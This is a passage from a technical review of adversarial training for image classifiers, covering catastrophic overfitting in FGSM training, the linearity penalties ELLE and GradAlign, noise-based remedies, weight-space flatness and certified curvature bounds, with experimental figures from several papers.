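### ELLE tests linearity without differentiating gradients

Rocamora and colleagues designed ELLE to avoid the double differentiation that makes GradAlign slow. It penalises departures from linearity between random points. One training step works as follows:

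1. Make an FGSM version of each image.
2. Pick two random points, $x_a$ and $x_b$, within the radius of the original image, and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the point between them, $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$.
4. Evaluate the loss at all three points and square the error, $\ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b)$.
5. Add $\lambda$ times the squared error to the loss on the FGSM image, and update the weights.

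The error contains only values of the loss, so training never differentiates a gradient, but the three extra points take up memory. For a smooth loss, the error is approximately

$$-\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,(x_a-x_b)^\top H\,(x_a-x_b),$$

which is the curvature along the line between the two random points.

This measure is close to zero for the linear classifier with weights of ±0.05, while GradAlign is exactly zero. Two random points within 8/255 typically differ by only 0.07 in score, which makes the error at most about 0.000006. LLR's search for the worst point gave a linearity error of 0.75 for the same classifier. A loss can therefore look almost perfectly linear at random points even when it curves sharply in the direction of an attack.

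In Rocamora and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, the ELLE error jumped when FGSM training collapsed, and penalising it prevented the collapse. But for the first 15 epochs, plain FGSM training worked despite errors about ten times larger than in training with ELLE, so it evidently didn't need that much linearity. They therefore built an adaptive version that starts with no penalty, switches it on at full strength when the error rises more than two standard deviations above its past average, and then lets it fade. At 8/255, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.78% to 44.32%. If linearity itself protected the network, relaxing the penalty should have reduced robustness.

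Large radii and long training are where ELLE is most useful. Rocamora and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ELLE and with N-FGSM, the method that adds noise before the attack step, and tested both with twenty-step PGD:

| Radius | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86% | 39.41% |
| 16/255 | 13.75% | 18.82% |
| 26/255 | 0.00% | 14.25% |

At 26/255, N-FGSM had collapsed and ELLE had not, although ELLE's accuracy should be compared with the 10% that a network would score by always giving the same answer. At 8/255, where there was no collapse to prevent, ELLE scored lower than N-FGSM. The middle row fits this pattern less well, because ELLE led by five points even though Rocamora and colleagues do not count N-FGSM as having collapsed there. Over such a long training run, the penalty may also reduce ordinary overfitting, as low-curvature activation functions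 did for Singla and colleagues.

ELLE also avoids a weakness of the cosine. When Rocamora and colleagues trained a network with a large GradAlign weight at 26/255, it ended up giving every image the same label. The ELLE error went to zero, as it should for a constant function, which is perfectly linear. But GradAlign's penalty rose to its value for perpendicular gradients, because the direction of a gradient means very little once its length is almost zero.

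Rocamora and colleagues found no collapse with ELLE in any of their main settings, but the method has been less reliable elsewhere. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, quotes benchmark results for 100-epoch training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ELLE averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. GradAlign averaged 47.99%, and multi-step training with averaged weights reached 50.49%.

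### Why does adding noise help?

A linearity penalty is one of several ways to prevent the collapse. *SORA* sorts the remedies into groups that include randomisation, regularisation and adaptive step sizes. Randomisation requires the least computation, and researchers have disagreed about why it works.

Wong, Rice and Kolter, who described catastrophic overfitting in 2020, proposed starting FGSM from a random point inside the allowed region. They suggested that the random start helps by making the attacks more varied, since plain FGSM only visits the corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing ten-step PGD to use only corners. This version scored 50.64% and ordinary PGD scored 50.48%, so the variety of the attacks was not what mattered.

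They proposed instead that the random start shortens the perturbation. After a random start, FGSM takes a step of size $a$ and clips the result to the radius. For an image with $d$ pixel values, the average squared length of the final change is

$$d\left(-\frac{a^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{a^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

With the recommended step of $1.25\epsilon$ and a radius of 8/255, the perturbation from random-start FGSM corresponds to a uniform change of about 7.1/255. A linear prediction is more accurate over this shorter distance, so the attack is more reliable. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well as the random-start version, at 45.35% against 45.60%. Plain FGSM with the full 8/255 step reached only 36.35%.

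Shortening the perturbation with a random start only lets FGSM training work at somewhat larger radii before it fails. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, and training failed at 10/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, it seemed to hurt: the random-start network had 0.1% robust accuracy, compared with 20.6% for plain FGSM, though each figure comes from a single run.

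Shorter perturbations can't be the whole explanation either. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives a noise-based remedy by simplifying GradAlign. It first replaces the comparison of gradients with a comparison of the network's outputs on attacked versions of the clean and noisy images, then drops the comparison and trains only on attacked noisy images. The resulting method is almost the same as N-FGSM. It treats the noise as part of the image and adds a full-radius attack on top, so the total change is larger than with plain FGSM.

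At a radius of 16/255, with noise of up to three times that radius, this method had 29.40% accuracy under PGD and 21.24% under AutoAttack. GradAlign had 27.00% and 18.56%, and took about four times as long. Cutout, mixup and CutMix, which blank out, blend or recombine training images, all left robust accuracy at 0%, so the noise evidently didn't work by adding variety to the images.

Noise prevents the collapse without a linearity penalty, but this doesn't show that linearity is unnecessary, because noise seems to indirectly make the loss more linear. Niu and colleagues found that noise raised gradient alignment considerably, while the three other augmentations did not. A network can't easily keep a filter that amplifies pixel noise if every training image is full of it, and when they added noise to a four-filter network like the one above, no Laplace filter appeared.

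Noise also raised alignment in training without attacks. If this kind of linearity protected networks, ordinary training on noisy images should make them substantially more robust. But training on noise barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, which suggests that this linearity isn't protective, although nobody measured the classifier's alignment.

### Is linearity necessary to avoid the collapse?

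Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, argue that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255. Robust accuracy kept rising after alignment had fallen considerably. Later in training, robust accuracy dropped and then recovered, even though alignment was almost zero. With GradAlign added, the drop didn't occur.

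The recovery is weak evidence. The network was tiny, and Sivashankar and Selvam say it could not match larger networks' performance. They also tested it only with ten-step PGD, and a short attack can stall on a network whose gradients point in unrelated directions. Pan recorded such a case, in which accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the same network. Testing with AutoAttack might have shown that some of the recovered robustness was not real.

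Their measure of alignment also uses random points. The gradient could vary a lot between random points but change little along the path of an attack, where FGSM relies on it staying nearly constant. Their claim may therefore be true of average linearity but not of linearity in the direction of the attack.

### Causing the collapse by changing the data

Nonlinearity explains how a network can do well on FGSM images without being robust, but not why training should suddenly produce such a network. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the reason in the data. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own simple pattern and added it to every image of that class:

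$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

Here $v(y)$ is a coarse pattern of +1s and −1s for class $y$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. They then ran FGSM training at radii of 4/255 and 6/255, where it does not normally collapse. The outcome depended on how $\beta$ compared with the radius:

- With patterns much weaker than the radius, training went as it does on the original images.
- With patterns much stronger than the radius, the network was highly robust, because no allowed change could hide them.
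- With patterns about as strong as the radius, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

In the last case, the patterns are enough to classify unperturbed images almost perfectly but not enough to classify attacked ones. To find out what the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images without patterns and on images with another class's pattern. A PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the original image content, while an ordinary network used only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network used both until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to behave like the ordinary one.

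Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut, in which the network drops complex robust features in favour of easy ones. Their experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed only the data. The effect also appeared with other datasets, a larger network and Euclidean perturbations. The experiment doesn't rule out a role for nonlinearity, and they link the shortcut to changes in the network's curvature. A network that relies on an easily hidden pattern would normally have a high loss on FGSM images. It can avoid this only if the FGSM step stops being harmful, which a sharply curved loss makes possible.

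### Recent accounts of the cause

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have proposed more explanations but have not settled on one. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it shared between classes, which is consistent with the network having learned a shortcut. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger in its training data.

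Niu and colleagues' collapsed networks at 16/255 averaged 74% accuracy on unperturbed images and 88% on FGSM images, which fits the comparison with a trigger. The perturbations made the images easier to classify, so they must have added information about the label. They can do this because FGSM uses the correct label to compute them.

Pan studied the collapse in much finer detail, saving the weights of an FGSM-trained ResNet-18 every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed at 44% to 46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness. So the FGSM loss barely registers the change and does little to reverse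 it. (This is flatness in weight space, and here it is harmful.)

In Pan's measurements, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. This order is expected if an inaccurate attack causes the collapse, although a third change could produce both.

In a different run, a network trained with Pan's own method but without its safeguard kept a cosine of 0.85 to the end of training, yet scored only 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan thinks the network had memorised the validation images, so the cosine may have been misleading about new ones.

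Other remedies work without an explicit linearity penalty. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm that shapes the one-step attack and reports no collapse at 8/255, with almost no extra computation. Pan's safeguard resets the weights to their running average whenever validation robustness drops sharply. Combined with a penalty on differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, it reached 50.45% under AutoAttack, about the same as multi-step training. Both methods may still preserve linearity indirectly, so neither result shows that it is unnecessary.

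### Linearity as an aid to the training attack

The linearity error $\gamma$ from LLR makes it possible to state precisely what linearity does for FGSM training. Write $g$ for the gradient at the image. No allowed change can raise the loss above $\ell(x) + \epsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma$, and the loss on the FGSM image is at least $\ell(x) + \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \gamma$. Subtracting one from the other gives

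$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta) \;-\; \ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}) \;\le\; 2\gamma .$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the worst loss within the radius is at most 0.2 above the loss that FGSM finds, so lowering the FGSM loss also lowers this bound on the worst loss. But the inequality doesn't limit the FGSM loss, which can be very large if the slope is steep. Training on attacked images lowers it.

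Most of the evidence fits the view that local linearity supports adversarial training by keeping the attack accurate. GradAlign and ELLE prevent collapses but produce little robustness when training doesn't include attacked images. GradAlign gained nothing where the attack was already accurate, and the adaptive version of ELLE did better at 8/255 by enforcing less linearity. Qin and colleagues' result also fits, since their networks trained with one or two PGD steps lost both linearity and robustness when the training attack failed.

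CURE and LLR are the main exceptions, because both produced substantial robustness without the ordinary adversarial loss. But both can also reduce the slope, so their success doesn't show that linearity protects a network when the slope stays the same.

### Experiments that could separate the two roles

A direct test of whether local linearity itself makes networks robust, or only helps the training attack, would keep that attack strong and vary only the linearity. Researchers could train networks with many-step PGD, penalize nonlinearity of the loss in some and reward it in others, and match the average gradient size. The more linear networks should be more robust if linearity protects them directly. If it only helps the training attack, robust accuracy should hardly change as long as PGD keeps finding perturbations close to the worst case.

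Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD training at 8/255 is a partial version of this test, and it showed no benefit. But multi-step training already makes the loss fairly linear, so the penalty may have had little left to change. A proper test would measure linearity in the trained networks, along both attack and random directions.

The opposite approach is to impose linearity without training on attacked images, while holding the slope fixed. The low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues came close to this, but their slope was steep and they gained very little robustness. Repeating the experiment with a small, fixed slope would show whether linearity adds protection there. Both tests would need AutoAttack or a stronger attack, because a highly curved loss can stall PGD and make the less linear networks look more robust than they are.

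## Can a network be smooth and still be fooled?

A smooth network can still be fooled in at least three ways. The loss may be smooth only near the images where training smoothed it, and bend sharply a little further out. The decision boundary may be so close to an image that a small perturbation crosses it even if the loss is perfectly linear, as in the linear classifiers that FGSM fools. Or the network may be confident in the wrong class within the smooth region.

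*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) proves that flatness limits how fast the loss can rise near an image, but also finds that attacked images often end up in flatter regions than the originals. The paper measures flatness in weight space, mostly in the last layer, so applying its results to CURE or LLR, which smooth the loss in input space, takes an extra step.

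### A measure of flatness that ignores the correct label

Split a network into two parts. The feature extractor turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and the last layer multiplies that list by a weight matrix $w$ to get the logits. Walter and colleagues use a measure called relative sharpness:

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \operatorname{tr}(H_w),$$

where $H_w$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights and $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. A low $\kappa$ means a flat loss. The factor $\|w\|^2$ cancels one kind of rescaling: doubling the weights and halving the features changes no logit, and it leaves $\kappa$ unchanged too. It doesn't cancel the shift that Opazo studied, which adds the same vector to every class's weights and so changes $\|w\|^2$ without changing any prediction.

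For the cross-entropy loss, the measure has a simple closed form:

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \cdot \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) \cdot \|\phi(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. Take two classes, with $\|w\|^2 = 4$ and $\|\phi(x)\|^2 = 4$. If the network is 60% confident, the sum is 0.48 and $\kappa$ is 7.7. If it is 99% confident, the sum is 0.0198 and $\kappa$ is 0.32, so the loss is 24 times flatter.

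The formula for $\kappa$ does not include the correct label, so when the network is 99% confident, $\kappa$ is 0.32 whether the network is right or wrong. The loss is 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong.

Confidence also flattens the loss with respect to the inputs. Walter and colleagues show this for ReLU networks by working backwards through the layers. If the Hessian is zero at the output, it is zero at every earlier layer, and it is nearly zero at the output when the network is very confident. But this holds only within each linear piece of the network, and an attack crosses many boundaries between pieces.

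### From flat weights to a limit on the loss

The proof works by exchanging a change in the image for a change in the weights.

1. Move the image by a distance of at most $\delta$. If the feature extractor never stretches distances by more than a factor $L$, the features move by at most $L\delta$.
2. Write the new features as $\phi(x) + \Delta A\phi(x)$, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection. If $\phi(x)$ has length at least $r$, then $\Delta$ is at most $L\delta/r$.
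3. Multiply by the weights. Because $w(\phi + \Delta A\phi) = (w + \Delta wA)\phi$, the logits are the same as if the features had stayed put and the weights had changed.
4. Expand the loss around $w$. The quadratic term is at most $\tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa$, and the remainder is at most $kmL^3\Delta^3/24$ for $k$ classes and $m$ features.

Suppose also that no image has length above 1 and that $w$ minimises the loss, so the linear term is zero. Then

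$$\ell(x+\text{change}) - \ell(x) \;\le\; \frac{L^2\kappa}{2r^2}\,\delta^2 + \frac{kmL^6}{24r^3}\,\delta^3 .$$

A flatter network gets a larger guaranteed radius, but only up to a point, because the second term doesn't contain $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss can rise by at most $\varepsilon$ within the distance

$$\delta = \frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\varepsilon}{km}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Perfect flatness in the last layer therefore provides very little robustness if the feature extractor is sensitive, because at a fixed $r$, doubling $L$ cuts this distance to a quarter. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a guarantee that is tight in practice.

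The assumption about the linear term is the most doubtful. Even when the weights minimise the average loss over a training set, the loss still has a nonzero gradient at each image unless the network gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1. In the two-class example, at a correctly classified image with 99% confidence, the linear term can be as large as $0.057\Delta$, while the quadratic term is at most $0.16\Delta^2$. The linear term, which the proof drops, can therefore be larger than the quadratic term for any $\Delta$ below about 0.36.

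### What happens along the path of an attack

Walter and colleagues trained four kinds of network normally on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11. They attacked the test images with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and measured $\kappa$ after every step. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $\kappa$ quickly rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero. Meanwhile the loss climbed into the tens and levelled off. (A loss of 10 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of about 1 in 22,000.)

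The other networks followed the same pattern on both datasets. The earlier layers of the WideResNet did too, where Walter and colleagues estimated sharpness on 500 images. They also show individual attacks on three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, in which sharpness rises and then falls.

The closed form explains the pattern. In the two-class example, $\kappa$ is 8 at the decision boundary and 0.32 when the network is 99% confident in either the correct or the wrong class. The attack therefore passes through high curvature at the boundary and ends in a flat region on the other side. The title of an earlier version of the work, *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), refers to these flat regions. They seem to be large, which fits the conclusion of *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that adversarial examples occupy dense regions of the input space.

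For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, a single threshold on sharpness distinguished attacked images from ordinary ones with 92% accuracy. The threshold would be a weak defence against an attacker who knew about it. Sharpness falls gradually from its peak as the attack continues, so the attacker could stop when it matches that of an ordinary image.

The experiment refutes the idea that low curvature at a point is a sign that the network classifies that point correctly. It doesn't refute the idea that flatness around a correctly classified image protects it, because these images had already crossed the boundary by the time they reached the flat region.

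### Flattening a network without moving its boundary

To vary sharpness without retraining, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They made adversarial perturbations with a deliberately weak attack, limited to a Euclidean length of 0.025. The original ResNet-18 had 90.33% accuracy under this attack. They then tracked the loss of each rescaled network along the attack paths.

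The loss rose steadily from the first step with small factors, but with large factors it stayed almost constant most of the way and then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues call the level part a basin. Flatter networks had wider basins, as the theory predicts.

But rescaling the logits doesn't move the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a score of 4.6, and the score falls in a straight line to zero at the boundary. The loss along the way is:

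| Position | Original weights | Weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At the image | 0.010 | almost 0 |
| Halfway to the boundary | 0.095 | almost 0 |
| At the boundary | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% past the boundary | 0.95 | 4.6 |

Rescaling the network makes the flat region of the loss around an image much wider, but misclassification still begins at exactly the same distance from the image. Flattening the loss this way extends the flat region only up to the decision boundary, so an image that starts with a small margin keeps it.

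Within a single network, images with lower sharpness tended to have wider basins, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. This may only mean that a network is usually more confident about images far from its decision boundary.

The comparison between networks is stronger evidence against this measure of flatness. Walter and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained ResNet and estimated that its basins were about 20 times wider than those of the normally trained network. Yet the trace of its Hessian was 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the normally trained network, so the far more robust network was, if anything, slightly less flat. They attribute this to its lower confidence.

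Walter and colleagues also attacked the rescaled networks with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Multiplying the last layer by 100 raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0% to 93%, its accuracy on unperturbed images. Perturbations made for the original network still fooled the rescaled one every time, so the gain was entirely gradient masking. They attribute the attack's failure to the lack of curvature. The vanishing slope is a better explanation, because PGD easily attacks a steep, straight loss, which also has no curvature.

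### Does flatness in the weights carry over to the inputs?

A network's confidence alone can evidently produce low curvature in its last layer's weights. Other measures of weight-space flatness correlate better with robustness, but mainly among adversarially trained networks.

Stutz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training. To measure flatness, they randomly changed each layer's weights by up to half the norm of those weights, attacked the images again, and recorded how much the adversarial loss rose. This rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss itself. The correlation was only 0.27 when they measured flatness on unperturbed images.

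The largest eigenvalue of the raw Hessian didn't correlate with robustness across networks. Rescaling one network's weights changed the eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting the network's robustness.

The table gives some of their results, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. A smaller rise in loss means a flatter network. Adversarial weight perturbation and Entropy-SGD are methods for finding flatter weights.

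| Training method | Rise in loss | Training images | Test images | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.21 | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| With SiLU activations | 1.71 | 94.4% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| With Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 53.9% | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| With extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

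Adversarial weight perturbation beats plain adversarial training by 8.5 points at the end of training, but by only one point if both stop early. Entropy-SGD found the flattest weights in the table but scored lower than plain adversarial training with early stopping. Flat weights seem to help mostly by preventing overfitting during adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues find that early stopping also leads to flatter weights, so flatness and early stopping overlap as explanations.

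Some theory connects flatness in weight space to flatness in input space. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* proves that training with a larger learning rate, which tends to find flatter weights, also lowers the expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The proof assumes that training is stable and close to convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that a ratio involving the sizes of the features, their input gradients and the weights doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

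The experiments there test whether an attacker can change the explanation of a prediction, given by the direction of the input gradient, while barely changing the network's output. For a ResNet-50 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large learning rate cut the sensitivity score from 0.61 to 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which directly seeks weights around which the loss is flat, cut it only to 0.30. The scores varied a lot between images. They are also weak evidence about whether an attack can change the label, because the steep linear classifier from earlier sections has a perfectly stable explanation but is easy to fool.

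Making the loss smoother in the inputs may not make it flatter in the weights. Walter and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Kanai and colleagues, which concluded that this smoothing often makes the loss less flat.

Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, directly penalised input curvature, measured by $\lambda$, the rate at which input derivatives grow from one order to the next. A lower $\lambda$ means a smoother function. On MNIST, strong penalties lowered $\lambda$ from about −2.6 to between −3.1 and −3.3. Accuracy stayed near 97.8%, while calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 0.012 to 0.008. Poschl concludes that the penalty mainly changed the network's probabilities rather than the position of its decision boundary. If so, it would probably do little against attacks, but Poschl didn't test any.

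In a separate MNIST experiment, Poschl trained networks on data with up to 40% wrong labels. The smoothest networks, which were smooth because they had learned less, made the most errors on test images (the correlation between $\lambda$ and test error was −0.91).

The weight-space results give more reason to be careful about how CURE and LLR are measured than to expect them to fail. Both penalties smooth the loss with respect to the inputs, and both keep the ordinary loss, which trains the network to classify those same images correctly. But curvature at those images could fall because the network has become more confident, so a strong attack is needed to check whether the decision boundary has moved.

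### Why a wide safe region needs a sharp edge

Walter and colleagues also argue that for a network to stay robust beyond a small neighbourhood, its loss must curve sharply away from the data manifold, the set of realistic images. They don't prove this as a separate theorem, but support it with experiments in which the loss stays level inside a basin and then rises steeply.

A calculation shows why something like this must be true. Suppose two images from different classes are a distance of 10 apart, and the loss for each image's label is at most 0.1 everywhere within a radius $R$ of that image. At the edge of the second image's region, the network gives the second class a probability of at least 90.5%, so the loss for the first label is at least 2.35. That loss must therefore rise by at least 2.25 over the distance of $10 - 2R$ between the two regions.

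If $R$ is 1, the loss has a gap of 8 in which to climb. If it starts out level, its curvature has to reach at least 0.07 somewhere in that gap. If $R$ is 4, the gap is only 2 and the curvature has to reach at least 1.1, sixteen times as much.

Robustness requires a loss that is smooth near the images and bends between the classes, not one that is smooth everywhere. CURE and LLR allow this, since they leave the loss free to curve outside the region they cover. A larger radius leaves less room for the loss to bend. This may contribute to the widening gap between the penalties and adversarial training at large radii, though adversarial training has to fit its transitions into the same space.

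### A guarantee from limiting curvature everywhere

A penalty at the training images can't guarantee anything about the loss elsewhere. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) instead computes a limit on curvature that holds for every input and uses it to derive a certified radius, a distance from an input within which no attack can change the label.

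They work with the logits and not the loss. Let $m$ be the correct class's lead over another class, $g$ the gradient of that lead, and $K$ a number that the curvature of the lead never exceeds at any input. The lower bound from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then carries over from the loss to the lead, and the label is safe up to the distance

$$\frac{\sqrt{\|g\|^2 + 2Km} - \|g\|}{K},$$

taking the smallest value over all the other classes. In the original bound, $\nu$ is the curvature at the image, so the result is exact only for a quadratic loss. $K$ covers the whole space, so the guarantee holds for the real network.

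Using the logits also removes the problem with confidence, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies $m$, $\|g\|$ and $K$ by 100 and leaves the certified radius unchanged. A small margin still matters, because the certified radius can't exceed $m/\|g\|$ however low $K$ is.

The hard part is finding $K$. Entesari and colleagues build it up one layer at a time. Suppose the first few layers stretch distances by at most $S$ and have curvature at most $C$, and the next layer has limits $s$ and $c$. Together they have curvature of at most

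$$sC + cS^2 .$$

The first term is the existing curvature, scaled by the new layer. The second is the new layer's own curvature, and it contains $S$ twice because the earlier layers magnify both the change in the input and the gradient passing back through them.

The curvature bound grows quickly with depth when layers can stretch distances. If each layer has a curvature limit of 1 and can at most double distances, the bound is 6 after two layers, 120 after four and 2,016 after six. If no layer can stretch distances, the bound after six layers is 6. The method also needs activation functions whose slope changes gradually, which rules out ReLU.

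Entesari and colleagues add the bound to the training loss as a penalty. To certify an image, they can tighten the bound by considering only comparisons with that image, because the most a network can change from one particular point may be less than the most it can change between any two points.

### What smoothness everywhere costs

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown. CRM is an earlier method that limits the network's slope.

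| Network | Training | Unperturbed images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Convolutional | Curvature bound | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Fully connected | Standard | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected | Curvature bound | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
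| No layer stretches distances | Slope limit only | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| No layer stretches distances | Slope limit and curvature bound | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The zeros for standard training mean that the method could not prove those networks robust on any image, though some images may have had no adversarial example within that radius.

Limiting curvature everywhere lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unperturbed images by almost 19 points. The fully connected network's accuracy did not fall, but it was much lower to begin with. After training with the penalty, the convolutional network was no more accurate than the fully connected one. CURE's networks, which are smooth only near the images, kept 81% to 83% accuracy, but they are also much larger.

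The last two rows best isolate the effect of the curvature penalty, because the slope has the same limit in both. The penalty raised certified accuracy by 1.6 points at the smallest radius and 5.1 at the largest, but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 4 points.

Some of the lost accuracy might come from a loose bound, which would force the network to be smoother than robustness requires. For one fully connected network, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of the images at 36/255, and PGD left 48.46% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so the certificates miss at most 1.3% of the images. The bound may still reduce accuracy by steering training towards functions simple enough for the bound to be tight.

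The certified radii are also small. They limit the Euclidean length of the change to an image, and a change of length 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each pixel value by 0.65/255, less than one step in an 8-bit file. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 443/255, four times the largest radius in the table.
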